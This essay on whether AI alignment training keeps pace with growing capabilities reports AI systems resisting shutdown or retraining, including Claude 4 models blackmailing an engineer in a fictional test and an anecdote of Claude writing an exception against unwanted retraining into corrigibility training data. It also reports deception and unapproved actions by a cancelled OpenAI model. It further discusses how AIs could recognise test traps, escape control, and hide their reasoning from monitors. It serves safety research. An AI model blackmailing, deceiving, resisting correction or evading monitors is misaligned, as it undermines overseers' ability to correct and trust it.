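Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance, so that the models can use judgement to apply broad principles to new situations. It also sets a few "hard constraints", which Claude should never break, for some especially high-stakes behaviours. Anthropic says rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company says it puts such limits on Claude's ethics mainly because its attempt to give Claude good enough values might fail.

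Hard constraints therefore serve as a backup in case Claude's drives turn out wrong. Carlsmith's objection to absolute prohibitions is weakest for rules like these. An AI has little good reason to, say, kill everyone, so an absolute ban on doing so gives up very little, and several bans can't conflict if refusing to act always satisfies them. But a short list of forbidden actions can't cover every action that would do comparable harm. For the rest, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement, where a subtle mismatch like the one between honesty and schmonesty could still matter.

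## Can training and testing keep up with the growing set of options?

The argument for a growing gap assumes that an AI develops its drives while training on a small set of options and then meets a much larger set. Natural selection left people in roughly that position, because technology changed much faster than genes could. But AI developers can keep training an AI as its options grow. If they introduce new options a few at a time and correct the mistakes that appear with each one, the AI's drives never have to generalise very far.

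The earlier food example shows how this could help. Suppose the trainers want the agent to seek energy. After training it on leaves, roots, berries and honey, they couldn't tell whether it wanted energy, sweetness or an equal mix of the two. If they resume training when ice cream and fat pudding appear, an agent that wants energy will take the pudding, while an agent with either of the other drives will take the ice cream and can be corrected. An agent that has learned to want energy will then ignore the sucralose drink, even though it has never seen anything like it. Some wrong drives would still produce the right choices from the longer menu, but adding foods can't increase the number that do.

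In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat, but not once the models could use tools and act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

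### Smaller steps

An AI may gain dangerous options as it becomes more intelligent, and Carlsmith proposes separating the two changes. Developers would raise an AI's capability only where it has no real opportunity to go rogue, either before or after the increase. They would then test it at its new level, and retrain it if necessary, before giving it work in which it could do serious harm. The AI would be equally capable in testing and in use, so only its situation would change. If developers can't manage this, Carlsmith wants the increase that brings dangerous options to be as small as possible.

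Carlsmith also suggests that developers keep training AIs on the tasks they actually perform. In the extreme case, developers would review a random sample of an AI's real work and train on it. If the AI couldn't tell which tasks they would review, its dangerous tasks would look just like its training tasks.

Reviewing a sample of the AI's tasks would work better against bad habits than against rare disasters. Suppose developers review one task in 100. If a bad habit appears in 300 tasks, they have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if an AI does something irreversible in a single task, there is a 99% chance they won't review that task.

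### Breeding for friendliness

Paul Christiano compares training to animal breeding, in which people choose the traits they want and watch the results. Suppose breeders selected humans for friendliness and corrigibility, which is a willingness to accept correction. Christiano thinks these humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the programme from then on, so that the supervisors improved along with those they supervised, it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities.

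A member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, replied with the example of tigers. Their orange fur is conspicuous to people, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection didn't remove it. Developers may likewise leave a dangerous trait in place because their tests can't detect it. The same person pointed out that deliberate breeding has side effects too, such as the breathing problems of pugs and bulldogs.

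The tiger is a better example than the pug. Breeders can hear a pug struggling to breathe and could have made breathing a higher priority, but a deer can't respond to a colour it doesn't see. Another participant in the discussion noted that developers have one large advantage over breeders, which is that they can give an AI billions of examples of the behaviour they want. However, developers still have to know which examples to include.

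### Options that nobody can safely rehearse

Developers can let an AI try most new options and correct it when it chooses badly. This doesn't work for an option like copying itself to computers outside their control, because if the AI succeeds, they can no longer correct it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader point that people normally learn by trial and error but can't do so with superintelligence.

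Good behaviour without such an option may also be poor evidence of behaviour with it. Suppose an AI's drives attach a penalty of 50 to disobeying and a value of 1,000 to the power it would gain if it succeeded. If its chance of success is p and failure has no further cost, disobeying changes its expected U by

$$1000p - 50$$

The AI obeys whenever p is below 5%. Developers could test it a million times in that range and never see it disobey, but it would disobey if p rose to 10%. It doesn't need to hide anything during the tests, because it really does prefer to obey when p is that low.

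Developers could stage a false opportunity to escape. If the AI believed it had a 10% chance of escaping, it would reveal the problem without doing harm. But an AI that recognised the trap would behave well, and more capable AIs will probably be better at recognising them. An AI that mistakes real systems for simulated ones is also dangerous, as Claude models did in the 2026 incidents.

Carlsmith is very worried about AIs that deliberately behave well in tests to mislead people, but also lists ways an AI that isn't doing this could fail. Better opportunities to gain power give it more reason to try, as in the example above. A wider choice of actions may show that its reluctance to go rogue was shallow. Greater intelligence may change how it understands the concepts its values depend on.

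Even so, Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares tend to exaggerate how much dangerous situations differ from those in training. Dangerous situations must differ from safe ones, but they needn't be radically unlike anything in training. An AI with access to a real server may be doing almost the same work as one with access to a copy. This is a fair criticism, though a small difference can sometimes be enough to change what an AI does. In the example, the AI's behaviour changes when its chance of success rises from 4% to 6%.

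### Work that people can't judge

Continued training also depends on evaluators who can tell good work from bad, which may be hard if an AI proposes a ten-year plan or a design that no human engineer fully understands. More training may even teach the AI to copy its evaluators' consistent mistakes, as in Friedl and colleagues' result.

Carlsmith hopes that AIs can help people evaluate the work of other AIs, an approach called scalable oversight. If it works, developers could keep training an AI on very advanced tasks, so its drives wouldn't have to generalise as far beyond its training. If it fails, training will be least reliable for the AI's most important work.

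AIs can already help fix problems that people know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers. Each tried to reduce one known failing, such as deception or flattery. It proposed a training method, tested it on another model for about half an hour, and used the results to improve it. Across ten failings, the best methods also worked on a test that the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

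So once developers can measure a failing, a shortage of human researchers need not delay the repair. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failings with public benchmarks, so that a fallible person didn't have to decide whether a fix had worked. They distinguish these failings from problems that are hard to supervise, where people could miss an automated researcher's errors.

An AI might also introduce its own preferences into the training it designs. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026) describes a user asking Claude Opus 5.5 to write prompts for generating training documents that would make a model more corrigible, even in extreme cases. Claude added an exception for changes the model found abhorrent. After the resulting training, the model never consented to retraining it objected to. Lundqvist calls this evidence highly anecdotal, and Claude's explanation was that it had most likely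 copied a common idea.

### When an AI revises its own drives

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to change its own drives. It would presumably understand what its trainers had wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* that it wouldn't change its drives to match, because it would use its current drives to choose its future ones.

The simplest version of this argument follows from the definition of U. Let x(W) be the option that an agent with drives W would choose. Since x(U) is by definition the available option with the highest U, for any other drives W

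$$U(x(U)) \ge U(x(W))$$

An AI that cares only about outcomes therefore gains nothing, by its own standards, from replacing U with W, as long as both would give it the same options. Suppose the agent with the sweet tooth is offered a pill that would make it seek energy instead, when the best foods available are the sucralose drink and the fat pudding. It would get a sweetness of 14 without the pill and 3 with it, so it would turn the pill down, even if it knew that its trainers wanted it to seek energy.

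Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with mistakes about facts. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve, because accurate predictions help with almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal, because keeping it makes the cheesecakes more likely to be baked.

People sometimes change their values, even fundamental ones. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to people's messy drives, which include preferences about what sort of person to be. An AI's drives might be messy too, but it would resolve conflicts between them in its own way. For example, curiosity leads people to seek information that may prove useful later, but people also value curiosity for its own sake. An AI without that attachment might replace its curiosity with a calculation of what information is worth. Yudkowsky and Soares think an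 AI reflecting in this way could undo developers' early progress towards humane values "in an afternoon".

They also expect small early differences to have large effects. They know several people who trace much of their personal philosophy to a single thought they had at around age six, and who doubt that the thought would have had the same effect on another day. These anecdotes are weak evidence about AI, but they illustrate how reflection could make an AI's eventual drives harder to predict from its training.

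The inequality applies to good drives as well as bad ones, so an AI that wanted exactly what its trainers wanted would have just as much reason to keep its drives. In the simple case, then, self-modification preserves a mismatch without making it larger. The gap can still widen indirectly, because an AI that wants to keep its drives has a reason to resist further training. If it did resist, its trainers could no longer correct it as new options appeared.

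Carlsmith imagines an AI that asks whether an action follows its instructions now, and obeys even if this will lead to its shutdown. Such an AI might not protect its drives. The inequality doesn't show that it would, because it covers only agents that choose by outcomes. Carlsmith adds that the AI would also reject building a disobedient successor, as another kind of rogue action. Developers would still have to instil this disposition before the AI could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's AIs can't yet rewrite themselves at will.

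### How well does alignment training generalise?

After the blackmail results, Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They tested it in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, it took the harmful action in 22% of cases on average.

They first tried the obvious approach, generating thousands of dilemmas similar to the tests and training the model on responses that avoided the harmful action. In a second version, they added more ethical reasoning to the responses by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight. They removed that instruction before training. In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead, and the AI gave advice in a chat.

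| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Harmful actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the other data, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model only gave advice in training and had to act in the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely, and when Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

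The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate automated assessment that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the tests without a matching improvement on such broader assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

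In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training also helped a little, though the model never needed the tools.

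These results are good evidence that alignment training can work in situations that don't closely resemble the training. They are weaker evidence about a much more capable AI, because people or existing models wrote all the test scenarios, and the harmful options were familiar. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to more capable models. They also don't claim that these methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

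Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious method generalised poorly. Together, the two accounts suggest that training can generalise well but that developers can't assume it will.

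Finding a problem doesn't ensure that training will remove it, either. In earlier reports on its models, Anthropic had described the biased reasoning and recklessness behind the 2026 incidents.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described most current models as pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want after the same reflection, but was still very worried about future models.

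### What testing can catch before release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. It cancelled the release in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help.

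Testing worked here in that it found serious problems and the company acted on them. The case also fits the idea that an AI may serve its developers less well as it becomes better at acting alone. But we can't tell from one model whether its greater capability or something else in its training caused the problems. Cancelling a release also doesn't remove the risk from using a model inside the company. Jain said OpenAI wants to make internal use safe too.

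A test that a model passes is harder to interpret. If a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 independent tests, developers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in similar situations, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests, including those that only a more capable AI could create.

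What developers do after a failed test also matters. Suppose one model in ten has dangerous drives, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and passes all the others. If developers discard every model that fails, about 1.1% of those they release will be dangerous. If they instead adjust each failing model until it passes, and the adjustments change its test results but not its drives, 10% will be dangerous, the same as without testing. For this reason, Carlsmith recommends keeping some tests out of training and using them only to check the results.

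Testers have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, but this reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly. Testers might use such methods to identify an AI that would disobey if its chance of success rose to 10%, while that chance is still below 5%, but Lindsey says the methods need further improvement and evaluation.
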